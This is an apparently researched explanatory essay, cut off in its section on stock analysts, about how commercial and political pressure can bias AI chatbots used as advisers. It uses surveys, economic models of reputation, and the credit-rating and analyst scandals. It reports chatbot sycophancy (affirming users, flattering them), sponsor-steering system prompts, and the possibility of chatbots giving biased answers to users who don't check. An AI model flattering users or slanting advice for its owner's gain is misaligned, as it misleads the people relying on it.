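# How commercial and political pressure corrupts AI systems that people rely on for advice, and how trust in them erodes

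## Why do people treat AI systems as authoritative sources?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them which washing machine to buy, what a politician said, or whether a rash needs a doctor. They are then using the chatbot as an adviser, meaning any person, institution or AI system whose judgement others rely on to make decisions. Doctors, newspapers, credit rating agencies and national statistical offices are also advisers in this sense.

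Private companies own the most popular chatbots. These companies need revenue, and governments can regulate them, sue them or buy from them. This creates a conflict of interest, because the best answer for a user is sometimes not the best one for the owner. An adviser is captured if it regularly settles such conflicts in favour of whoever pays or threatens it. Conflicts of interest and capture both existed long before computers.

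Controlling an adviser is useful only while people trust its advice. People's trust in chatbots needs explaining, because chatbots make mistakes and their owners' commercial interests are well known.

### Judging the source when the answer is hard to check

Someone who asks whether to refinance a mortgage cannot check the answer without learning what a mortgage broker knows, which is the work they hoped to avoid by asking. So they judge the source by its reputation, its manner, and its record on questions they could check, such as how many grams there are in an ounce. A source is authoritative for someone when they accept its answers on grounds like these, without testing each one.

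In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying them. Car repair is the usual example. A mechanic says the timing belt is worn and charges £400 to replace it. The car runs well afterwards, but it would do so even if the old belt had been sound, so the owner never learns whether the repair was necessary. A melon is not a credence good, because the buyer can judge it by eating it.

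A lot of advice is hard to check, even after following it. A person who takes the job an adviser recommended never sees how the other job would have gone. The usual protection is a second opinion, but some people can't get one. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's own chatbot, some users said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

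### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to the common complaint that society needs more trust, since trusting a fraudster is a misfortune. She argued that people need to trust only the trustworthy, and that to do so they need evidence they can assess. In her distinction, trust is the user's belief that an adviser is able and honest, and it can change independently of trustworthiness, which is whether the adviser actually is.

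Reliance, a third concept, means acting on the adviser's answer. It usually follows trust but can continue after trust is gone. For example, a commuter who no longer believes the timetable may still wait for the only bus.

In 1995, the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed that trusting an adviser depends on believing it has three qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the matter at hand. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person accepts. A car owner, for example, needs a mechanic who can recognise a worn belt, cares how much the owner spends, and tells the truth about the belt even when business is slow. Ability alone isn't enough, because a skilled but dishonest mechanic can invent more convincing faults.

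Chatbot users often combine benevolence and integrity into one assumption, perceived neutrality, which is the belief that the adviser has no stake in the answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, write that users commonly assume chatbot responses to be roughly objective. They state this as background and did not measure it. The claim is plausible because a program has no personal finances and no visible commission, and users can easily forget that its owner may profit from the answer.

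### How many people ask, and what they ask about

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About a quarter used chatbots every day. The share who used them at all was 49%, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). About four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, 13% used them to get news, and a quarter or fewer asked them for medical advice. Six in ten read the AI-written summaries that now appear above ordinary search results, so AI-written answers also reach many people who have never used a chatbot.

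Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied messages directly in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which avoided relying on what people remember and admit in surveys. They sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and had software classify one message from each, so that no researcher read any. They classed 49% of messages as "asking", meaning that the user sought information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions. Another 40% were requests to produce something, such as an email or code, and the remaining 11% expressed a view or feeling.

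"Practical guidance", which includes health, fitness and how-to advice, made up about 29% of messages. "Seeking information", which includes questions about products to buy, grew from 14% to 24% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues illustrate the difference with running, where the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are the same for everybody but a training plan fits one runner's goals and fitness. A runner can catch a wrong qualifying time by looking it up, but has no official version to compare a mediocre training plan with, so the plan is much closer to a credence good.

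ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025. By August 2026 more than a billion people used it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and "asking" was still the largest category outside work. The Claude study used a much narrower category, conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. About 6% of conversations qualified. Of those, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

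Only a minority of people use chatbots for news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey by the Reuters Institute, found that weekly use rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and that only 1% of respondents called AI their main source. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted the news chatbots provide, compared with 17% of non-users. The survey cannot show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already trust them are more likely to use them. A third of those who used chatbots for news had asked one to assess how reliable another news source was, which means they were treating the chatbot as an authority on other sources.

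People can evidently rely on AI without much enthusiasm for it or trust in the companies that make it. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about six in ten Americans lacked confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly. Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect harm from AI, even though they use chatbots the most.

### How readily people defer

People defer to AI systems partly because of what they already believe about machines. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how confident an AI system seems to observers. In the first, 113 participants watched another agent decide which of two patches of visual noise concealed a faint striped pattern, then rated the agent's confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers presented the agent sometimes as a person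 and sometimes as a robot, but used the same statistical rules to generate the behaviour of both. Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46, and they also rated the robot more competent and more trustworthy.

The gap persisted when the researchers removed the robot picture and changed only the label, to "computer algorithm". It also appeared, though smaller, in a general knowledge task about which of two countries has more people. The gap was widest early on and narrowed as participants watched more choices, which suggests that people start with an expectation. The last experiment tested this by first showing participants one algorithm that chose correctly 79% of the time and another that did so 54% of the time. When both then performed identically, participants still attributed more confidence to the one that had been more accurate.

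In the fifth experiment, 52 participants made the choice themselves, saw what an adviser had chosen, and could change their minds. When the adviser disagreed with them, they switched in about 30% of cases. They switched more often for the "computer algorithm" than for the person, with estimated odds roughly four times as high. These were small judgements about stripes, with no conversation and little at stake, so the figure should not be applied to advice about mortgages. The effect also did not extend to naming the emotion on a face, where participants overall attributed no more confidence to the algorithm than to the person.

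Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people accepted AI recommendations more often when the system expressed high confidence, even when the recommendation was wrong. Low stated confidence led them to reject accurate suggestions, so an adviser that admits it is unsure loses some influence.

Landrum et al. (2026) found that people generally regard AI health advice as competent but still give licensed clinicians more credit. People sceptical of medical authority may rate AI advice more favourably, so some of the trust doctors lose may move to chatbots.

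The best counterevidence comes from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot far above the human adviser for rationality, trustworthiness and persuasiveness, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were not statistically significant.

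People who say on a questionnaire that they trust an adviser, then, may not rely on its advice. But the chatbot in this experiment put little pressure on participants. Its instructions didn't tell it to take a side, and when it suggested a sum, the average was almost the same as the human advisers' (£36.70 against £35.90). When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it drifted towards the user's view. The researchers coded 87% of the chatbots as affirming what the participant was doing, compared with 47% of the human advisers. Researchers call this tendency to agree and flatter "sycophancy". Participants who saw their adviser as more agreeable also tended to see it as less manipulative, whether the adviser was a person or a program. If people infer benevolence from agreement, a program can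 easily seem benevolent by agreeing with them.

Other evidence suggests greater reliance. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people held 20-minute conversations with an AI system and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites work in which few people accepted badly justified moral advice. People do weigh the reasons they are given, which protects them from poor arguments, but less so from good arguments for the wrong product.

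### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which mattress is best for a bad back. The chatbot uses a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and someone can influence the result at each stage of training.

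In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. If thousands of pages in that text praise one brand of mattress, the model becomes more likely to name that brand when asked about bad backs. Whoever selects the text therefore influences the model's answers, as does, more diffusely, everyone who wrote it.

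A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training teaches it to give good answers, and the developer decides what "good" means. Chatterji and colleagues explain that developers may train the model on examples of ideal replies, or reward it for replies that a second model grades highly. Anthropic reshaped Claude's advice in this way after finding sycophancy in 25% of its conversations about relationships. The company created artificial relationship dilemmas, had the model write two replies to each, and had another copy of the model grade them against the company's written principles. In Anthropic's stress tests, the next model was sycophantic about half as often on relationship questions, though the company cautions that it cannot credit the new training data alone because other things had also changed. Anthropic wanted franker advice, but a developer could use the same method for other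 aims.

Although the weights are now fixed, the text that goes into the model can still change. The operator, the business that deploys the model in a product, writes standing instructions called the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question. The user usually cannot see them. A furniture retailer that runs a shopping assistant could add a sentence about which mattresses to favour. Wu and colleagues showed with airline tickets that even a suggestion like this can steer recommendations.

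Many chatbots also search the web or a database before answering and add what they find to the model's input, which is called retrieval. Retrieval gives the model recent prices and reviews, but it also lets the people who write the pages and the company that ranks them influence the answer. Some products also store information from earlier conversations and add parts of it to the input, such as the user's tight budget or a brand they once liked. Whoever decides what to store and when to use it can also shape the advice. This memory makes answers harder to compare, because two neighbours who ask the same question may get different mattress recommendations for reasons neither can see.

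### One answer from one owner

The owner of a search engine can also reorder its results for everyone and sell places among them. But the results appear as a list of entries by different people, whose names are visible, so the reader can notice where they disagree. A chatbot merges its material into one reply in an even tone, which hides any disagreement unless the reply includes it.

Links to sources help those who follow them. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents often or always click through from a chatbot to the original news story, against 19% from search. Most of that gap exists because only about 9% of people in the countries concerned use chatbots for news. This implies that roughly four in ten of those users say they click through regularly. A link can confirm what a newspaper reported, but it helps much less with the question about the mattress, where the user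 wanted a judgement.

A car owner who doubts one mechanic can go to another, but someone who doubts a chatbot and asks a friend may get an answer that came from the same chatbot. Asking the chatbot again the next day usually means using the same weights and system prompt, although OpenAI, for example, updates both from time to time. The wording will vary, but a bias in the weights or the prompt would affect every version of the answer. The chatbot's owner can also change the advice for all its users with a single edit that they may not notice, whereas a dishonest mechanic has to deceive customers one by one.

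## Why would an adviser that depends on its credibility risk it?

An owner that can bias every answer with one edit still needs a reason to do it. Companies would pay for a place in a chatbot's answers only because people act on them, so an owner that lost its users by selling answers would have nothing left to sell. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, made a similar argument after the 2008 financial crisis. Borrowers paid for the grades, but the agencies said the risk to their reputation kept them from being lax. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examined this defence in a formal model and concluded that reputation keeps an agency honest only under certain conditions. Most of these conditions also appear in a simpler model.

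### When bias pays

Suppose an adviser earns a profit of π in each period that it is honest. If it bends its answers, it earns an extra g, which might be commission from a mattress maker. In each period of bias, there is a probability p that the public finds out. After exposure, the adviser has to be honest, and it permanently loses a share s of its honest profit. Money that arrives later is worth less. The discount factor δ is today's value of £1 due next period, so if δ is 0.9, that pound is worth 90p today.

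One period of bias brings in g immediately. If exposure follows, the adviser loses sπ in the next period and in every period after that. In today's money those losses are sπ(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which adds up to sπδ/(1−δ). Exposure happens only with probability p, so the expected loss is p times that sum. Bias pays when g is larger than the expected loss, and dividing both sides by π gives:

g/π > δps/(1−δ)

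An adviser that plans to stay biased until exposure faces the same choice in every period, so the same condition applies to it.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and s is 1, so that exposure destroys the business. If p is 0.5, the threshold on the right-hand side is 4.5, and bias pays only if it adds more than 4.5 times the honest profit. If p is 0.01, the threshold is 0.09, and bias pays if it adds more than 9%. An adviser with an honest profit of £100 million a year is worth £1 billion in today's money. Earning another £10 million a year from biased answers raises its value to about £1,009 million if p is 0.01, even though exposure will almost certainly come eventually and leave it with nothing. If p is 0.5, the same scheme cuts its value to £200 million.

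Exposure rarely costs an adviser everything. Users may stay because the alternatives are worse or because leaving is a nuisance, like the commuter who still waits for the only bus. Rating agencies had an unusually firm hold on their customers, because financial regulations required many investors to hold highly rated bonds. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit rating industry*, note that the big agencies remained very powerful even after the crisis had ruined their reputation. If exposure costs only a fifth of profit, the thresholds fall to a fifth of what they were:

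| Chance of exposure per period (p) | Threshold for g/π if exposure costs all profit (s = 1) | Threshold for g/π if it costs a fifth (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.018 |

Impatience has a similar effect. A company about to run out of cash, or a manager who will collect this year's bonus and leave, cares much less about profits ten years away. If a company values each year's profit half as much as the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.5), and exposure would wipe out all its future profits, a 1% chance of exposure deters only gains below 1% of a year's profit.

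An owner can also choose which answers to bias. If a chatbot recommends a £900 mattress over an identical one at £400, anyone who compares the two can embarrass the company. If it always picks the sponsored one of two decent mattresses, no single answer is wrong, and a user who suspects bias has no proof. Much advice is a credence good, meaning that people can't easily judge its quality even after using it, so an owner can often find a bias that is unlikely to be detected. The gain from each answer may be small, but a chatbot gives so many answers that the gains can add up.

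An adviser can become biased without anyone weighing the profit against the risk to its credibility. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes shopping platforms where AI agents choose products for customers and tend to favour those they see first. As the platform adjusts its ranking to earn more and sellers adjust their listings to sell more, each can learn by trial and error that exploiting the agents' habits is profitable. They don't need to agree to do this, and the platform doesn't need to understand why its ranking works. Such a bias would be harder to expose than a bribe because there's no contract or email for a journalist to find.

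### Threats work like payments

Instead of paying for gentler answers about a minister, a government can threaten to cancel a contract, open an investigation or block a merger. The same inequality applies if g is the loss the adviser avoids by complying and π is the profit it would still make after refusing.

Suppose a company earns £100 million a year, £40 million of it from government contracts. If it refuses the government's demand for biased advice and loses the contracts, it keeps £60 million, so g/π, the ratio of the gain from bias to honest profit, is 40/60, or about 0.67. With δ at 0.9 and s at 1, complying is more profitable if the chance of exposure is 1%, but not if it is 50%. Now suppose the government can take away £90 million. Refusing leaves £10 million, g/π rises to 9, and complying is more profitable even at a 50% chance of exposure. A commission only raises the gain from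 bias, while a threat also shrinks the honest profit that was supposed to protect the adviser's integrity. A government with enough power over a company can therefore corrupt its adviser even when no advertiser could afford to.

### A listener who knows about the bias

In the model so far, users believe the adviser until it is exposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a listener who knows from the start that the adviser is biased, and by how much. The better-informed adviser sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" when the adviser loses nothing by lying.

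For example, suppose the right amount for a customer to spend on a mattress is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. Only the adviser knows the amount, and it would like the customer to spend £100 more than that, which is a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the difference between what the customer spends and what that side prefers.

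The adviser can't credibly name the right figure, because if the customer believed it, the adviser would add £100. The customer knows this and would subtract £100, so the adviser would add £200, and so on until the figures carried no information. Vaguer advice can stay credible. With amounts measured in thousands of pounds from 0 to 1, an adviser could use only two messages, "cheap" below a cutoff c and "good" above it. A customer who hears "cheap" spends the middle of the lower range, c/2, and one who hears "good" spends the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. When the right amount is exactly c, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would prefer a different cutoff. The amount it wants, c + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between the customer's two responses, so c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4, and c = 0.3.

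The adviser therefore says "cheap" when the right amount is below £300, and the customer spends £150. Above £300 it says "good", and the customer spends £650. There is no room for a third message, because the same reasoning requires each range to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is £400 here. Even if the lowest range had no length, the next two would need £400 and £800, and the whole scale is only £1,000. With a bias of £250 or more, even two ranges don't fit, and the adviser conveys nothing.

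The adviser gains nothing from slanting its advice. The customer still spends the right amount on average, £500, but the spending matches the need less closely, which hurts both of them. An adviser whose customers understand its interests would do better if it could prove that it had given up those interests.

All of this depends on the listener knowing about the bias. A user who believes a chatbot has no stake in the answer doesn't subtract anything, so the chatbot can give an exact figure that is £100 too high every time and keep the gain.

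### Trusting and sophisticated clients

Real markets contain both kinds of listener, and so does the model in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010). In the model, a company wants to sell an investment that may be good or bad. A rating agency privately receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating. The company pays only if it wants the rating published, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. Sophisticated investors allow for this arrangement, while trusting investors take the published rating at face value and buy more of anything rated good.

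Bolton and colleagues assume that if the agency praises an investment it believes to be bad, and the investment then defaults, investors recognise the lie and ignore the agency from then on. They admit that this is somewhat extreme, since in practice a lie is hard to tell from an honest mistake even afterwards. The agency inflates its ratings when the fee it can earn by misleading trusting investors exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation. This is the same inequality as before, except that the gain now depends on how many clients are trusting. Inflation is therefore more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail, even if the agency's staff and principles stay the same. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, also stresses that a reputation is worth more at some times than at others.

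For chatbots, the model predicts more bias as more users assume the chatbot is neutral. Wary users protect themselves but do little for anyone else, because the owner can still profit from users who trust it. The owner may also have an advantage over a rating agency, which publishes the same grade to everybody. A chatbot answers people one at a time and sometimes remembers them, so it could give careful answers to users who check and biased ones to users who don't.

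In the model, two truthful agencies serve the market worse than one truthful agency, because a company can collect two opinions and publish only the better one. Two truthful agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

This result only partly applies to chatbots. A mattress maker can choose which chatbots to sponsor and quote the one that praised it, but it can't stop a customer from asking another chatbot. Bolton and colleagues contrast their result with their earlier model, in which banks give advice about their own products and competition always reduces overselling. A chatbot whose owner sells the things it recommends is more like those banks than like a rating agency, so competition should help its users.

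### Building a reputation in order to spend it

Some advisers may be honest on principle and others only while honesty is profitable, and outsiders can't tell which is which. Mathis and colleagues built their model of rating agencies around this uncertainty, defining an agency's reputation as the public's belief that it is honest on principle. Jeon and Lovo explain that the fee for a good rating rises with that reputation, because investors listen more to an agency they believe. An opportunistic agency therefore has a reason to imitate a principled one at first. Once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate its ratings if rating complex products is a major source of its income.

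An adviser still building its reputation gives up a small fee today to protect larger fees later. Once its reputation has peaked, it can expect later fees to be no larger than today's. The simple inequality shows a similar effect. At a 1% chance of exposure, the gain from one period of bias must exceed about 0.17 to be worth taking if honest profit grows by 5% a period, but only about 0.09 if profit is flat. Gains between those two figures therefore become worth taking when growth stops.

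AI companies can be expected to give honest recommendations while they compete for users, and to be most tempted to distort them after users have stopped checking. Years of honest recommendations are therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness than they seem, because a company willing to exploit its users' trust later would have given them too.

Mathis and colleagues also found that this outcome does not occur when a large enough share of income comes from business without the conflict. For a chatbot, the obvious source of such income is subscriptions. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that OpenAI's advertising business, launched in February 2026, had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by 31 August. OpenAI states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and the revenue figure is not evidence that they do, but OpenAI now has a growing business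 that depends on the goodwill of sellers.

Ji and colleagues modelled a single chatbot platform that sells both subscriptions and advertising. They assumed that advertising makes the service less useful, partly because users who suspect commercial influence rely on it less. The platform takes this loss into account and often advertises anyway, accepting some lost trust in exchange for the revenue. They also assumed that better service makes each advertisement more valuable. If the same is true of biased recommendations, then g, the gain from bias, grows as a chatbot improves, so improving the chatbot will not by itself keep its owner honest.

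In this model, advertising can pay for useful service to people who would otherwise get none, and a moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers than a ban or no limit. But subscribers who see no advertisements can pay more for the same service, because advertising has made the cheaper plans less attractive.

### When a government can buy silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, asked when a government can keep bad news about itself out of the press. In their model, several media outlets hold the same proof that the government is bad. An outlet that publishes alone wins the whole extra audience, worth a, while outlets that publish together share it. The government can offer each outlet a payment to stay quiet, and staying in power is worth r to it. Payments are also awkward to make, so delivering £1 of benefit to an outlet costs the government £τ.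 (The Greek letter tau here stands for the cost of legal risk, disguise and so on.)

The government has to pay each outlet as if it were the only one that would publish. If all five outlets published, each would earn only a fifth of a, but an outlet that expects the others to stay quiet could publish alone and earn all of a. Silencing n outlets therefore costs nτa, and the government buys silence if this is less than r. Suppose the story is worth £10 million to a sole publisher, τ is 2, and staying in power is worth £110 million. Each outlet then costs £20 million to silence, so the government would pay if there were five outlets but not if there were six.

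A government can reward an outlet without cash, for example by giving it exclusive interviews. An owner with other businesses is also easy to reward, which means a low τ. Besley and Prat point out that the car maker FIAT, which controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers until 2003, stood to gain from limits on car imports from Asia. Across 88 countries, they found that leaders had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market and 5.2 years where it didn't. They found a similar gap between countries with concentrated and dispersed newspaper ownership, but warn that neither comparison shows cause and effect.

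An AI market with a few large providers looks easy to capture by these standards. Entry is expensive, and some owners have cloud, advertising or hardware businesses that a government can help or harm. AI providers may also gain less from honesty than newspapers do. A newspaper that reports a minister's scandal sells more copies that day, but a chatbot that answers frankly about the minister probably attracts few new users, because most people came to ask about something else.

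Besley and Prat assume in their model that if a single outlet publishes a story, every voter finds out. Chatbots would offer less protection than the press does in that model, because a frank answer from one chatbot reaches only the person who asked. A government could therefore gain a lot by capturing just the most popular provider. But chatbots aren't the only source of political news, and most people don't use them for it, so a government that wanted to hide a scandal would still have to keep it out of the newspapers.

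### Why the market might keep advisers honest

Some economists think that reputation largely keeps advisers honest. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley model a market in which borrowers pay for their own ratings, and reputation still ensures that the ratings reflect sound judgement. Some distortion remains because borrowers can hide ratings they dislike, but charging borrowers does not by itself corrupt the agency.

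The inequality can easily support this view. Suppose bias would add 20% to profit, with a discount factor of 0.9. If exposure destroys the business, honesty is more profitable once the chance of exposure is just above 2% per period. If exposure costs a fifth of profit, the chance has to be above 11%. Neither figure is high for a product that millions of people use every week, and an owner that depends on repeat customers has a lot to lose.

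Testing a chatbot is also much easier than auditing a rating agency, because a researcher can ask the same question a thousand times in an afternoon instead of waiting for a bond to default. If one answer in a hundred is biased, asking 500 questions of the same kind has about a 99% chance of producing at least one biased answer. Recognising that answer is harder, because the tester needs an independent measure of the right one. Such a measure exists for the price of a flight but not for a choice of career. Answers that depend on a user's history may also never appear in a test.

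Users can do some of the checking themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports tests of twelve language models instructed to favour sponsored products. A request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) for a comparison table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and to zero in every OpenAI model. Such a comparison costs a fraction of a cent, and the paper predicts that this will limit how much extra sellers can charge for a sponsored product. The prediction depends on people knowing to ask, and someone who trusts the first recommendation has no reason to.

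Rivals help by giving users somewhere else to go, which raises s. But they also reduce honest profit, so the adviser has less to lose. Suppose a sole provider earns £100 million a year and would lose £50 million of it after exposure. If competition cuts its profit to £30 million, it can lose only £30 million a year, even if every user would leave. The evidence from ratings is also mixed. Jeon and Lovo cite one study in which competition from the agency Fitch led its two larger rivals to give higher and less informative ratings, and another in which Standard & Poor's entered the market for insurance ratings with stricter standards than the incumbent.

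Even an adviser that cares a lot about its reputation may not give its honest opinion. A researcher who built one ratings model argued in a column for VoxEU, an economics website, that worrying about reputation differs from worrying about reliable ratings. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by the economist Beatriz Mariano in which a rating agency is unsure of its own information and wants to look accurate. When nearly everyone agrees on whether a project will succeed or fail, the agency ignores what it has learned and repeats the common view. A chatbot owner who wants satisfied users has a similar reason to let the chatbot agree with them, and users who mistake agreement for goodwill will reward it.

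Market discipline is weakest for people who can't shop around. *Just Ask for a Table* includes a test in which the user is in financial distress and the sponsored product is harmful. A better prompt or a price-comparison site doesn't help such a person much, because the loss occurs as soon as they take the recommendation.

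## What happened to advisers paid by those they judged?

Reputation protects users only if the adviser would lose a lot of business when exposed. Credit rating agencies, stock analysts, medical researchers and search engines all took money from companies whose products they assessed or listed. In each case the public eventually learned how the money could affect the advice, and most people kept using the advice.

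### Credit rating agencies

John Moody began selling bond ratings to investors in 1909, in a printed manual. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its rating ranges from AAA, the highest, down to "junk". In the early 1970s the rating agencies started charging the companies and governments that issue the bonds. Photocopiers may have encouraged the change, because they let investors share a manual that only one of them had bought. In the model in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023), charging investors is efficient if the agency can stop them from using ratings they haven't paid for, but otherwise too few ratings are produced.

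Mortgage securities later became a large source of fees for rating agencies. An investment bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only when those below it have nothing left. Suppose a pool is worth $100 million. If an agency estimates that losses won't exceed 10% even in a severe downturn, the bank can sell $90 million of the pool with the top rating, AAA. If the estimate is 20%, only $80 million qualifies and the bank earns less, so it benefits from shopping around for the lower estimate. Before the crisis, 80–95% of a typical pool of risky mortgages was rated AAA.

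The rating agencies earned up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage security and up to $750,000 for a collateralized debt obligation, usually a second pool built from tranches of other pools. These figures come from *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), which summarises a two-year inquiry into Moody's, Standard & Poor's and several banks. Internal emails showed that agency staff knew their ratings would not hold and delayed tougher criteria to "massage the … numbers to preserve market share". Even after the agencies adjusted their models for riskier mortgages, they often didn't apply the new versions to securities they had already rated.

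Homeowners' defaults exposed the bias in the ratings. In July 2007 Moody's and S&P began mass downgrades, and over 90% of the AAA ratings given to mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007 eventually fell to junk. All 75 of the 2006 AAA securities from Long Beach, a lender to people with poor credit, became junk. *The Credit Rating Crisis* counted more than 11,000 downgrades of securities that had started at AAA. Only six private-sector companies in the United States held that rating in early 2010, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to find the causes of the crisis.

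The Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". It blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, but also flawed computer models and a lack of staff and money for the work despite record profits. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* quotes S&P's reply to the Senate findings, which said that S&P, like many others, had not foreseen the speed and extent of the housing downturn. That is probably true of the extent, but it doesn't explain why staff held back stricter criteria to protect market share. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the federal government and a group of states, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017.

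Investors stopped buying the products whose ratings had failed worst, and new issues of mortgage securities without government backing almost ceased. But the larger agencies kept nearly all of their market. Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, cited official figures that put their share of all ratings at 98.8% at the end of 2007 and 96.5% at the end of 2012.

One reason was the law. In 1936 a US regulator barred banks from holding bonds rated below investment grade, known as junk bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in its own rules and accepted only those of S&P, Moody's and Fitch. A bank could therefore still need a Moody's rating even if it no longer trusted Moody's. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove references to ratings wherever possible, but Banker & Tradesman reported that it did little to change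 who pays for them.

Bond funds' use of credit ratings rose after regulators began removing federal rules that relied on them, which suggests that those rules were not the only reason for using ratings. In *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income*, Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2022) searched the funds' official filings for ratings in the investment mandate, the terms that limit what a manager can buy. The share of funds using ratings rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020 in the United States, and from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021 in Europe.

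Baghai and colleagues give three possible explanations. Funds compete for clients by promising to limit risk, and clients can check a limit based on ratings. Ratings are also a convention, and one fund gains little by switching to a better measure that nobody else uses. Finally, sophisticated investors may never have lost much trust in the ratings of ordinary company bonds, since the worst losses were on mortgage products that most funds didn't hold. Some investors who seem to rely on ratings without trusting them may therefore have trusted them all along.

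Contracts are also hard for a manager to ignore. Charles Schwab paid $119 million to settle with investors who sued over a fund that had departed from its stated policies. Some clients also name the agencies they will accept, so a newer agency can't win that business by being more careful. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its programmes.

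In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress abolished a banking regulator with a similar conflict of interest and gave its work to other regulators. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw Washington Mutual, the lender that owned Long Beach and supplied 15% of the office's budget. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the office logged nearly 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years but considered no enforcement action until the bank began losing large sums in 2008. Its director referred to the bank as a "constituent". Abolishing the office took one law, whereas replacing credit ratings would have meant rewriting thousands of private contracts.

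### Stock analysts at investment banks

When a company first sells shares to the public, it pays an investment bank, the underwriter, to manage the sale. The same bank employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. In the 1990s, analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who didn't. In 1992, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal Morgan Stanley memo that proposed a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

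Michaely and Womack measured the effect on the advice in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999). They took 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 and collected the 214 "buy" recommendations that analysts issued on them within a year. The underwriter's own analysts made 112, and analysts at other firms made 102. For each share they calculated an excess return, its return minus that of companies of similar size.

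| Period | Average excess return, underwriter's analyst | Average excess return, other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| The year after it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend a client's shares after the price had fallen, when the client most needed help. Over the next year, those shares did 18.4 percentage points worse than shares other analysts recommended. After adjusting for company size, industry and timing, the gap was still 15.5 points.

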